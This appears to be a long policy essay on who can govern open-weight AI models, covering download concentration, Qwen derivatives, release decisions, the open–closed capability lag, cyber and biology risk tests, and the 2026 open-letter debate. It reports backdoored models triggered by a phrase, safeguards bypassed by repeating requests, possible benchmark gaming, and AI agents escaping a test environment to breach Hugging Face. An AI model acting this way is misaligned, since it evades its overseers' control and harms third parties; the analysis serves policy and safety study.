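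A community may be able to correct some of the bias in a model it cannot rebuild. Suppose the council finds that its model gives less helpful answers to people who write in imperfect English. Staff can send it pairs of questions that differ only in grammar, fine-tune the model and repeat the test. This may remove the bias from answers about housing but leave it in letters the model drafts. Staff cannot find out which training texts or ratings caused the bias. The council may not need that information, but anyone trying to keep the bias out of the next model would.

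The source of a flaw matters more when the flaw is hidden. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a file contains a certain phrase. Someone with the weights might discover this by testing the model or studying its internals. Without the training data, they could not tell whether an attacker planted the flaw or the model picked it up by accident, so they would not know what else to look for. Fine-tuning might remove the response to that phrase but leave a similar response to another phrase.

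Access to a model's weights helps least with consent, because people whose work a developer used usually cannot confirm that it was used or have it removed. Authors obtained $1.5 billion from Anthropic through a court, even though Anthropic's models are closed. People who will accept money can therefore settle a dispute about consent without changing the model, although these authors needed a legal system to do it. This makes the first premise too strict.

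Recall fails for a different reason, which is that other people have copies of a model once it is openly released. Even Moonshot, which has the data, GPUs and know-how behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, could not recall it. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it immediately. Giving communities more resources would not enable them to recall an open model.

The second premise is therefore true of removing or explaining something a model has learned, but much weaker for adding something it lacks.

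The first premise also depends on what it means to make a change hold. A fair test is whether the group controls the version that most people get by default. Requiring a decision to hold for every copy would be too strict, because no software project can force people to install its latest version, and no open-source community would then govern anything. The maintainers of a software library usually have this control, since most users install whatever the project publishes next. Moonshot controls the default version of Kimi, and a community's improved copy is one alternative among many.

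### Widder, Whittaker and West on openness and power

Widder, Whittaker and West made a broader version of the argument in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They published a later version in *Nature* as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024).

Widder and colleagues write that outsiders can examine an open system (transparency), use it for their own purposes (reusability) and build on it (extensibility). The most open systems offer a good deal of all three, which allows some auditing and experimentation that would otherwise be impossible. They accept that this kind of openness is necessary for many people to share control of AI, but deny that it is sufficient.

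Their reason is that, besides a model, developers need data, labour, development software and computing power, and only a few large companies have enough of these to build and run large systems from start to finish. Widder and colleagues call the decisions developers make while building a model "editorial". People who receive the finished model can build on these decisions but did not take part in them. Even the most open non-commercial projects usually rent their computing power from large technology companies.

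They also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. A company that releases a model benefits from volunteers' unpaid improvements and gets other people to build on its technical standards. It can also cite its openness when asking for exemptions from regulation. Widder and colleagues say they wrote the paper because the companies lobbying hardest for such exemptions were often the ones that open AI was supposed to challenge.

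Their claim about building models has held up well, and the costs of a large training run support it. The claim that openness entrenches the companies that practise it looks weaker now, because Meta's early lead in open models gave it little protection. Meta had released the models that much of the field built on, and in January 2025 Llama models handled 37.4% of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A year later the figure was zero, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so some people may still have been using Llama.

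Openness helped Meta's competitors learn. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that when Llama was the best open model, researchers in both the United States and China used it for their experiments. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, argues that even partial openness can help firms outside the leading group gain skills and catch up. These accounts fairly qualify the view that openness helps large companies consolidate their position. But the models that replaced Llama on OpenRouter came mainly from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which could train their own. Power moved from Meta to other companies, and volunteer communities gained much less.

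### Who makes the models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence on the third premise. The researchers obtained Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. To limit the effect of automated downloads, they counted each user at most once a day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For 2,875 of the most popular models, trained annotators also recorded details such as whether the training data were available.

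One problem is that some programs keep downloading old models that hardly anybody uses. For many of their results, the researchers therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. They measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to study markets:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one developer's share of downloads. H would be 1 if a single developer had all the downloads and 0.1 if ten developers had equal shares. Squaring the shares gives the largest developers the most weight.

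Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of model downloads. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an image model, led thousands of people to make their own variants, often to imitate a particular artistic style, and concentration fell steeply. Companies' models dropped from about 70% of downloads before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models by individuals with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, together took 14% of recent downloads. Among models created in the last year of the study, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

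Many popular uploaders do not train models from scratch, which partly explains why these figures seem to contradict the claim that a few companies are in control. The most downloaded account in the last year of the study, lmstudio-community, repackages other developers' models so that they run more efficiently. It had 16.4% of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues call such groups intermediaries and attribute over 22% of recent downloads to three of them. Intermediaries influence which models people can run on ordinary computers, but they have no control over the training.

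Repackaging does not fully explain the growth of developers outside the top 20, whose share of downloads still rose from 20% to more than half when the researchers credited downloads of adapted models to the makers of the original models. A likely reason is that most people download small models, which many groups can afford to make. The median download in 2025 was a model with 406 million weights. Pre-training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 1,700 GPU-hours by the formula C ≈ 6ND, and costs a few thousand dollars. A university department or a determined group of volunteers could pay for that several times over, with different data each time, so the third premise is false for models of this size.

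More people are adapting models, but a growing number of them cannot check the models' origins. Models with publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights made up 83% of downloads by summer 2026, and those with more than 100 billion made up 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Most of the open models above 100 billion weights that Americans released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. The main exceptions were Thinking Machines' Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large.

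The count overstates American dependence because it includes many copies that the chipmaker AMD converted to suit its own hardware. But it still suggests that most companies, let alone volunteers, cannot train an original model at this scale. Download counts are also a poor guide to the influence of large models. A cloud company may download a large model once and serve it to millions of people, while automated tests may download a small one thousands of times without anybody using it.

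### How many models build on Qwen

Derivatives, which are models adapted from other models, give a better idea of who depends on whom. Lambert and Brand identified them from the label in which an uploader names the original model. They left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only changed the file format. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

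The 69% may be unusually high, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. The count also covers only derivatives of about 1,500 well-known language models. But Qwen had held at least 40% since May 2025, and other counts show a similar pattern. Stanford researchers found that 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 used Chinese base models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. By summer 2026, Hugging Face had 151,448 Qwen derivatives, against 82,506 for Google's models, and people were adding about 200 more each day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

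The people who made these derivatives changed Qwen in many ways, but they all started from a model pre-trained on data Alibaba chose. If that data contained a planted flaw, thousands of derivatives could inherit it, and their makers would have no way to trace it. The derivatives could all share this weakness even though their makers' decisions looked independent.

Yet Alibaba cannot give these people orders or switch off their derivatives, and they can use another company's model for their next project, as many did when they left Llama. Much of Qwen's popularity comes from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights had about as many downloads as all the models from Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A fully open project could replace models of this size far more easily than it could replace Kimi K3.1 Pro. People depend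 on Qwen partly because it is convenient, and they could reduce that dependence if they had a strong enough reason.

### Control over use and control over the next model

Having a model's weights gives people considerable control over how they use it today. If a host raises its price, customers can move the model to another host or to their own machines. In June 2026, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform for running web applications, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, which attributes companies' interest in open models to cost and control. The town council can also keep residents' questions private by running its own copy.

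Users of a downloaded model also do not have to worry about being cut off. In summer 2026, export controls briefly barred people overseas from using Anthropic's Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Organisations abroad that relied on it had to wait or find a substitute. The same order could not have stopped anyone from running a model they had already downloaded.

Some developers keep part of this control through their licences. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model it released in October 2026, requires businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before they offer the model as a service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro has a similar rule, while DeepSeek's licence has none. Such rules let the developer influence which large hosts compete on price.

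Many organisations may need control only over how they use a model. Lambert observes that people often set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. The council could answer housing questions with the same model for years, as long as it supplied the current rules with each question.

The developer decides how to train the next model and whether to release its weights. An organisation that wants the improvements has to accept these decisions or do without. A billion downloads of an existing model give nobody a say in its successor, so download figures do not refute this part of the central argument.

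### When developers stop releasing their best models

Access to a developer's next model can change quickly, as it did at Alibaba. From 2024 the company ran an open-weight line of Qwen models and a closed line of larger models called Max. On 13 August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model it had opened, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. Three months later, on 16 November, it launched Qwen4-Max, which has the same number of weights, 2.4 trillion, and offered it only through its own services. Alibaba promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models but gave no sizes or dates, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

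Alibaba therefore returned to its earlier practice after a brief exception. People kept the copies of Qwen3.8-Max they had downloaded, but those expecting the next version on the same terms did not get it. The makers of more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives had no formal say in the decision.

Alibaba also removed material about cyberattacks from Qwen4-Max's training data while keeping material about defence, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but outsiders can fine-tune Kimi to see how much of the ability comes back. They cannot do that with Qwen4-Max because Alibaba has kept the weights, which it may have done to protect its revenue, to limit misuse or both. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* says that Alibaba's new security measures followed incidents that raised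 concern about open-weight models and hacking.

Meta's change was larger, though it did not abandon open weights. After years of promoting Llama as open source, it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and did not disclose its size or design, according to LeMagIT's *Muse Spark*. In August it released the weights of Glimmer, a version with 30 billion weights. In October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. People who relied on Llama in 2024 can still download new Meta models, but no longer its best one. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

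Other companies have moved in the opposite direction. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. The Decoder attributes the change to competition from successful open models. Hugging Face reports that Baidu went from no releases on its site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that MiniMax also switched from closed to open releases.

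Foster explains such decisions as "strategic market openness". A company gives away one part of its technology to gain customers for another part, or to weaken a competitor that charges for what the company gives away. Alibaba, for instance, distributes Qwen through its cloud business, so wider use of Qwen can bring it cloud customers. On this view, a company's openness lasts as long as it helps the company, but competition may keep it worthwhile. Foster expects openness to remain important and perhaps to grow.

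This gives users some influence over the next model. When people can easily switch, a company that closes its models risks losing users to one that keeps its models open, and Baidu appears to have responded to that risk. But this pressure mostly affects whether a company releases weights and on what terms, and has much less effect on what data it trains on. People who object to the use of their forum posts gain little by switching, because a competitor that releases its weights may have trained on the same posts.

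### How much of the argument survives

The argument that communities cannot govern models they cannot rebuild holds for very large models when people want to remove something that training put in, find out where it came from or decide what goes into the next version. A fully open model would let them find the source, but they would still need someone to pay for retraining. The argument does not hold for small models, which communities can afford to rebuild, or for issues that an organisation can settle on its own machines. It also understates communities' ability to add things to a model, such as a neglected language.

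A defender of open weights might reply that most communities don't need the largest models. The council can answer housing questions with a much smaller one, and such models keep getting cheaper to build. This is a strong reply for people who use models, since they can choose a less capable one that they control. But it doesn't help people who are affected by a model they don't use. The novelist whose book went into Kimi's training data gains nothing by running a small model, and neither does someone whose bank account a criminal empties with the help of a large one.

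Closing the weights would not give these people control either. Customers of a closed model depend on its developer for almost everything in the table, including the price, the logs and which languages it handles well. The exception is recall, because a developer can recall a closed model but nobody can recall one whose weights are public.

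## The safety argument for restricting open release

People who want to restrict the open release of AI models start from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI models can help people cause grave harm, such as a large cyberattack or an epidemic.
2. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, monitor their use or keep safeguards on them.
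3. A developer that keeps the weights keeps those controls.
4. Withholding the weights therefore delays the day when people can use dangerous abilities without any controls.
5. The delay is worth what it costs.

If all five hold for a model, its developer should not publish the weights, or at least not yet. The argument does not apply to most open-weight models, because they are too weak to help anyone do grave harm.

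Restrictions vary in length and scope. A developer might publish the weights two weeks late, after specialists have tested the model, or give them only to approved researchers. Alibaba keeps its largest Qwen4 model closed while promising to publish smaller ones. A government could require tests before release, or ban the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Longer and broader restrictions have greater drawbacks, which makes the fifth premise harder to defend, so someone can accept the argument for a short delay but reject it for a ban.

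The second premise is the least disputed. In its comparison *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, describes the developer's loss of control after release as permanent. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into the model.

Most users of the largest open models still rely on a hosting company, which can look for misuse and ban customers. Mozilla suggests running Kimi K3, for example, on 64 or more AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But a banned customer can try a less careful host, and a well-funded gang or a government can rent the processors.

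The third premise is only partly true. Criminals could hide behind resellers, as the companies accused of distilling Claude allegedly did. Closed models can also do damage before any customer uses them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Still, imperfect controls make misuse slower and more expensive, and they give the developer a way to respond. Anthropic could tighten its account checks, whereas Moonshot can do nothing about a downloaded copy of Kimi.

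### What a release adds to existing risks

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, other open models and existing tools already make possible. For example, a chatbot that explains how to pick a lock can help a burglar, but it adds marginal risk only if it helps more than sources the burglar already has, such as library books.

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made added risk central to the debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that anyone assessing a release should first specify the threat, then establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor should then look for evidence of added risk, ask how hard that risk would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainties. When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found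 too little evidence to tell how much open models added to the risk from existing technology. Later that year, the US Commerce Department used the same test in a report on open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting releases at that point.

The risk added by releasing an open-weight model depends on how its abilities compare with those of models people can already download. Suppose a new model writes convincing fraudulent emails in Portuguese. If ten other downloadable models do this equally well, the release adds almost no risk, however much email fraud there is. But if the new model can break into a common type of hospital software and no other downloadable model can, the release adds a serious risk. This is true even if a closed model has the same skill, because the closed model's developer could refuse such requests.

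The second case shows why it matters whether a new model is compared with open or closed models. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that frontier includes closed models. An open-weight model could meet this standard and still give criminals abilities they didn't have before, if safeguards had kept them from using the closed models.

Judging releases by their marginal risk can also let the total risk keep growing. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, and a regulator that judged releases one at a time might never find one worth stopping. The regulator would need a fixed limit as well, such as a level of ability at which no developer may publish weights without further safeguards, whatever competitors have already released.

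### How much time withholding buys

A developer that withholds its weights delays dangerous access only until somebody else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. A simple formula for the gain is:

gain = (h − b) × min(d, r) + P

Here d is the number of months the developer withholds the weights, and r is the number of months until another developer releases an equal model. The expression min(d, r) is the smaller of the two. Each month, the release would add harm worth h and benefits worth b. P is the later harm that defenders prevent by using the extra time to prepare.

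Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March that is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, and decides to withhold the weights for a year. A rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model on 1 July. The company's decision delayed public access to this capability by four months, and withholding the weights for the other eight months has no further effect. If release would have added $30 million of damage and $10 million of benefits a month, the delay prevented a net loss of $80 million. Permanently banning only that company from releasing the weights would have prevented the same loss, because the rival would still have published in July.

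Preparation could be worth more than the delay. If hospitals used the four months to fix enough flaws to halve the damage from July onwards, they would save $15 million a month, or $180 million over the following year. If nobody warned them, P would be zero. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare.

Withholding a model can also do more harm than good. If release would cause $10 million of damage and $30 million of benefits a month, withholding the model for four months would lose $80 million, unless preparation during the delay made up for it. Often nobody knows whether the damage or the benefits would be larger. This is a good reason for a short delay, because a company can still publish the model after a month of testing, but it cannot recall published weights if the tests find a danger.

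The formula treats r as fixed, but the company's own decision may change it. Competitors can study, fine-tune and distil published weights, so withholding them may slow the rival down. But withholding them may also encourage the rival to publish sooner, to win users who want an open-weight model. Which effect is stronger probably varies from case to case.

A restriction that covered every developer capable of building such a model could make r much longer. This is the main reason to prefer a common rule to one company's restraint. But Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so an American or European rule about release would change r little unless China adopted a similar rule.

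Averages also don't show how bad the worst outcomes could be. For an engineered epidemic, h would be a very small chance multiplied by an enormous loss, so people whose estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a hundred will differ by almost as much on the value of a four-month delay.

### How far open models trail closed ones

For a company deciding whether to publish the weights of a leading closed model, r is roughly the open–closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Several groups measured this lag in 2026.

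AISI tested models' hacking ability in two ways. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. It also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten tries. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting whether an attack on a well-defended network would succeed.

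The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and combined the results of many tests into a single scale of ability. CAISI then compared the model with American ones and found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking.

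Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the index to identify the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than it. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on a hacking version of the index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

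Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, published a comparison of open-weight and closed models in December, which HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises. Artificial Analysis often changes its index, so Raschka used one version of it for every model since May 2024. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the date the weights came out to the first public closed model with at least the same score.

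The table gives the main results. The CAISI figures are the time between the releases of GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched.

| Source | What the models did | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
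| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General tests | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General tests | The best available each day | 4 months on average |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka in HeadTopics, December 2026 | General tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

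Timing explains some of the differences. The lag Raschka measured for K3.1 Pro grew by 29 days in 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. The lag always grows between releases and falls when a strong open-weight model comes out, so measuring it on release day gives its lowest value. Edwards and Emberson's average includes the days in between.

The estimated lag also depends on how a match is defined. Edwards and Emberson counted an open-weight model as having caught up if there was at least a 5% chance that it was as good as the closed one. When they required its estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

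Open-weight models also tend to fall further behind closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. On a public test of fixing software bugs, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test, in which models rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. The private test may separate strong models better, but a forum analysis from the same year, covering 17 benchmarks, also found a longer lag on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Edwards and Emberson suggest that developers of open-weight models may work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks.

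The lag also varies by skill. AISI found a longer lag for extended attacks than for short tasks, but it considers the evidence on extended attacks weaker because it has fewer simulated networks to test them on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. The longer lag that Lee and Barry found in October would fit open-weight models catching up slowly after those jumps, though Lee and Barry used different tests from AISI's.

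All these figures start from the day a closed model became public. The lag would be longer if measured from the day a company first had the ability, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their models back for months, whereas Lambert estimates in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai probably takes days to release its own. The months before release give defenders time to prepare only if the company uses them to warn defenders or help them fix flaws.

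A lag in months also does not measure how much more capable the leading model is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on one version of the Artificial Analysis index, matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older. By then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

Lyptus Research measured AI models' hacking ability by estimating how long a human would need for the tasks the models can complete. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Closed models can therefore handle hacking tasks about twice as long as open-weight models can at any given time. On the same trend, a two-week delay corresponds to a difference of about 6% in task length, a four-month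 delay to a factor of about 1.6, and a seven-month delay to a factor of about 2.3.

Keeping the best models closed probably delays public access to their hacking capabilities by four to seven months. The delay is longer for someone with only one graphics card. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one card scored 23 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used, while the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below.

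### What tests of biological and cyber risk have found

The value of those months depends on how much harm the released models would add, and the evidence on that is thinner. In biology, the most useful studies compare people or models with and without the new tool. In 2024, the research organisation RAND had teams plan a fictional biological attack, some with an AI model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, but the models in that study are now far out of date.

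OpenAI came closer to measuring marginal risk in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, as a determined misuser might. The modified model was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI cited these results when it decided to publish. A stronger model could produce different results, and few developers of open-weight models have described a test as thorough.

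In July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but more than other Chinese models did. CAISI graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were accurate, so the result reflects the model's safeguards and does not show that the answers would help anyone make a weapon. Filtering the training data may reduce the danger, but the evidence comes from much smaller models.

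The evidence on hacking is stronger because researchers can safely test a model on real software in an isolated environment. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but complied after the request was repeated a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 tasks that involved building an attack without a stated malicious purpose. A closed developer also has difficulty telling attackers from security staff, but it can look at the customer's identity and other requests before deciding whether to allow a task.

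Open-weight models are also cheap to run. One long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker may accept a high failure rate when about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Claude.

Other results are more reassuring. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The model never reached the most serious outcome, which was running code of its choice on the target, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 of the tasks. At that point, the most dangerous hacking skill was still largely confined to closed models.

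In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied the period after a software maker publishes a security fix but before users receive it. In controlled tests on six releases of the Firefox browser, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to produce working attacks for roughly $1,000 per release. Skilled people could already do this, so the added risk is that more people can now afford to do it and can act quickly. This finding also gives browser makers a strong reason to shorten the period.

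Attackers have begun using such tools. Researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. This attack alone does not show how much the agents contributed or whether the attackers would have succeeded without them. For current open-weight models, then, the first premise is well supported in hacking but much less so in biology.

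### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had used controlled environments to train the model to find such flaws.

Selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 first. Z.ai planned to open its paid service more widely next and publish the weights last. While the model ran only on Z.ai's own servers, the company could screen requests and monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of misuse. It acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model. It then published them, and the model's Hugging Face page has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month.

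Z.ai's scores give a rough idea of what the release added. On CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, *GLM-5.3* lists 84.5% for the new model and 83.3% for DeepSeek's August version of V4-Pro, so the improvement was small. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, compared with 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 78.0 and 76.5 for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The release therefore made available a model that is considerably better at turning flaws into attacks than Kimi K3, though not as good as the best closed models. Z.ai ran these tests itself, but its score of 24.4 for the older GLM-5.2 is close to the 21.4 that CAISI measured independently.

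On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the announcement of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. OpenAI, whose own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, competes with Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests such alarm may be excessive, citing Kimi K3's failure to run its own code in any of the joint tests. But K3 scored far lower than GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's version of the same benchmark, so its failure is weak evidence about the newer model.

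Lambert thought one company's precautions hardly mattered because other developers would soon publish a similar model. "If not GLM-5.3, then another model," he wrote. He called for governments or industry groups to prepare everyone who maintains software.

Later events partly support his view. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about ten weeks after Z.ai's two-week delay was due to end. K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than K3. Moonshot's and Z.ai's test scores are not directly comparable, but withholding GLM-5.3 permanently would probably have delayed open access to similar hacking ability by two or three months.

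The two weeks did little to hold attackers back, so most of the benefit had to come from what defenders did in that time. Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This work was useful, but two weeks is a short time to fix widely used software, and hospitals and small firms often take months to install fixes.

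Before the tests were complete, Z.ai also committed to publishing the weights. It announced that it would publish them after the necessary safety evaluations, but did not name any result that would have stopped it. A delay for testing protects people more reliably if the developer decides beforehand what finding would make it wait longer.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument about openness. On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter urges the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to pay for computing power and shared training data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied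 within days.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggested. The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and opposes a ban. He argues that banning American businesses from using them would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse a model. Both sides favor targeted measures against unlawful distillation.

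Amodei's greatest concern is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. It could train such models in secret for its army and never publish the weights. Open weights matter more to his second concern, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that a model will have dangerous aims of its own. To address this, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

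The letter would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". This works reasonably well for a closed model, which a company can change or withdraw after the first serious incident, but badly for open weights, because nobody can recall the copies after the harm has been demonstrated. Amodei's proposal deals with this better, but he does not say what test result should block a release, and the two sides would probably disagree most about that. He also thinks the tests would have to be global, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten it too.

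Amodei disagrees with the letter about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. According to the letter, defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and if more people examine a model, more people will find its faults and build safeguards. It also says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them concentrates power. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

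Hugging Face's experience supports the letter's argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, safeguards on leading American models prevented them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI risk group SaferAI, replies that this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

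A software maker that finds a flaw can repair it once for all its customers, an advantage that grows as models find flaws faster. But each customer then has to install the repair, and Ament and colleagues showed that an attacker with an open-weight model can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Wide access to models probably helps large software makers and cloud companies, which repair their systems quickly, and is more dangerous for organisations with old equipment and few technical staff.

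Hugging Face needed a capable model that would carry out its requests, and a closed model could have served as well if its developer had approved Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer their strongest hacking models to registered organisations. Such schemes keep the controls that open release gives up, but they let the developer decide who counts as a defender. A small clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software may also never apply.

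Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that a manufacturer can send to every customer overnight. Amodei's point about attack and defence is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking, even though there is better public evidence of what open-weight models can do in hacking. This is a good reason to test models for the two risks separately and to accept a longer delay before the open release of a model that fails the biology tests.

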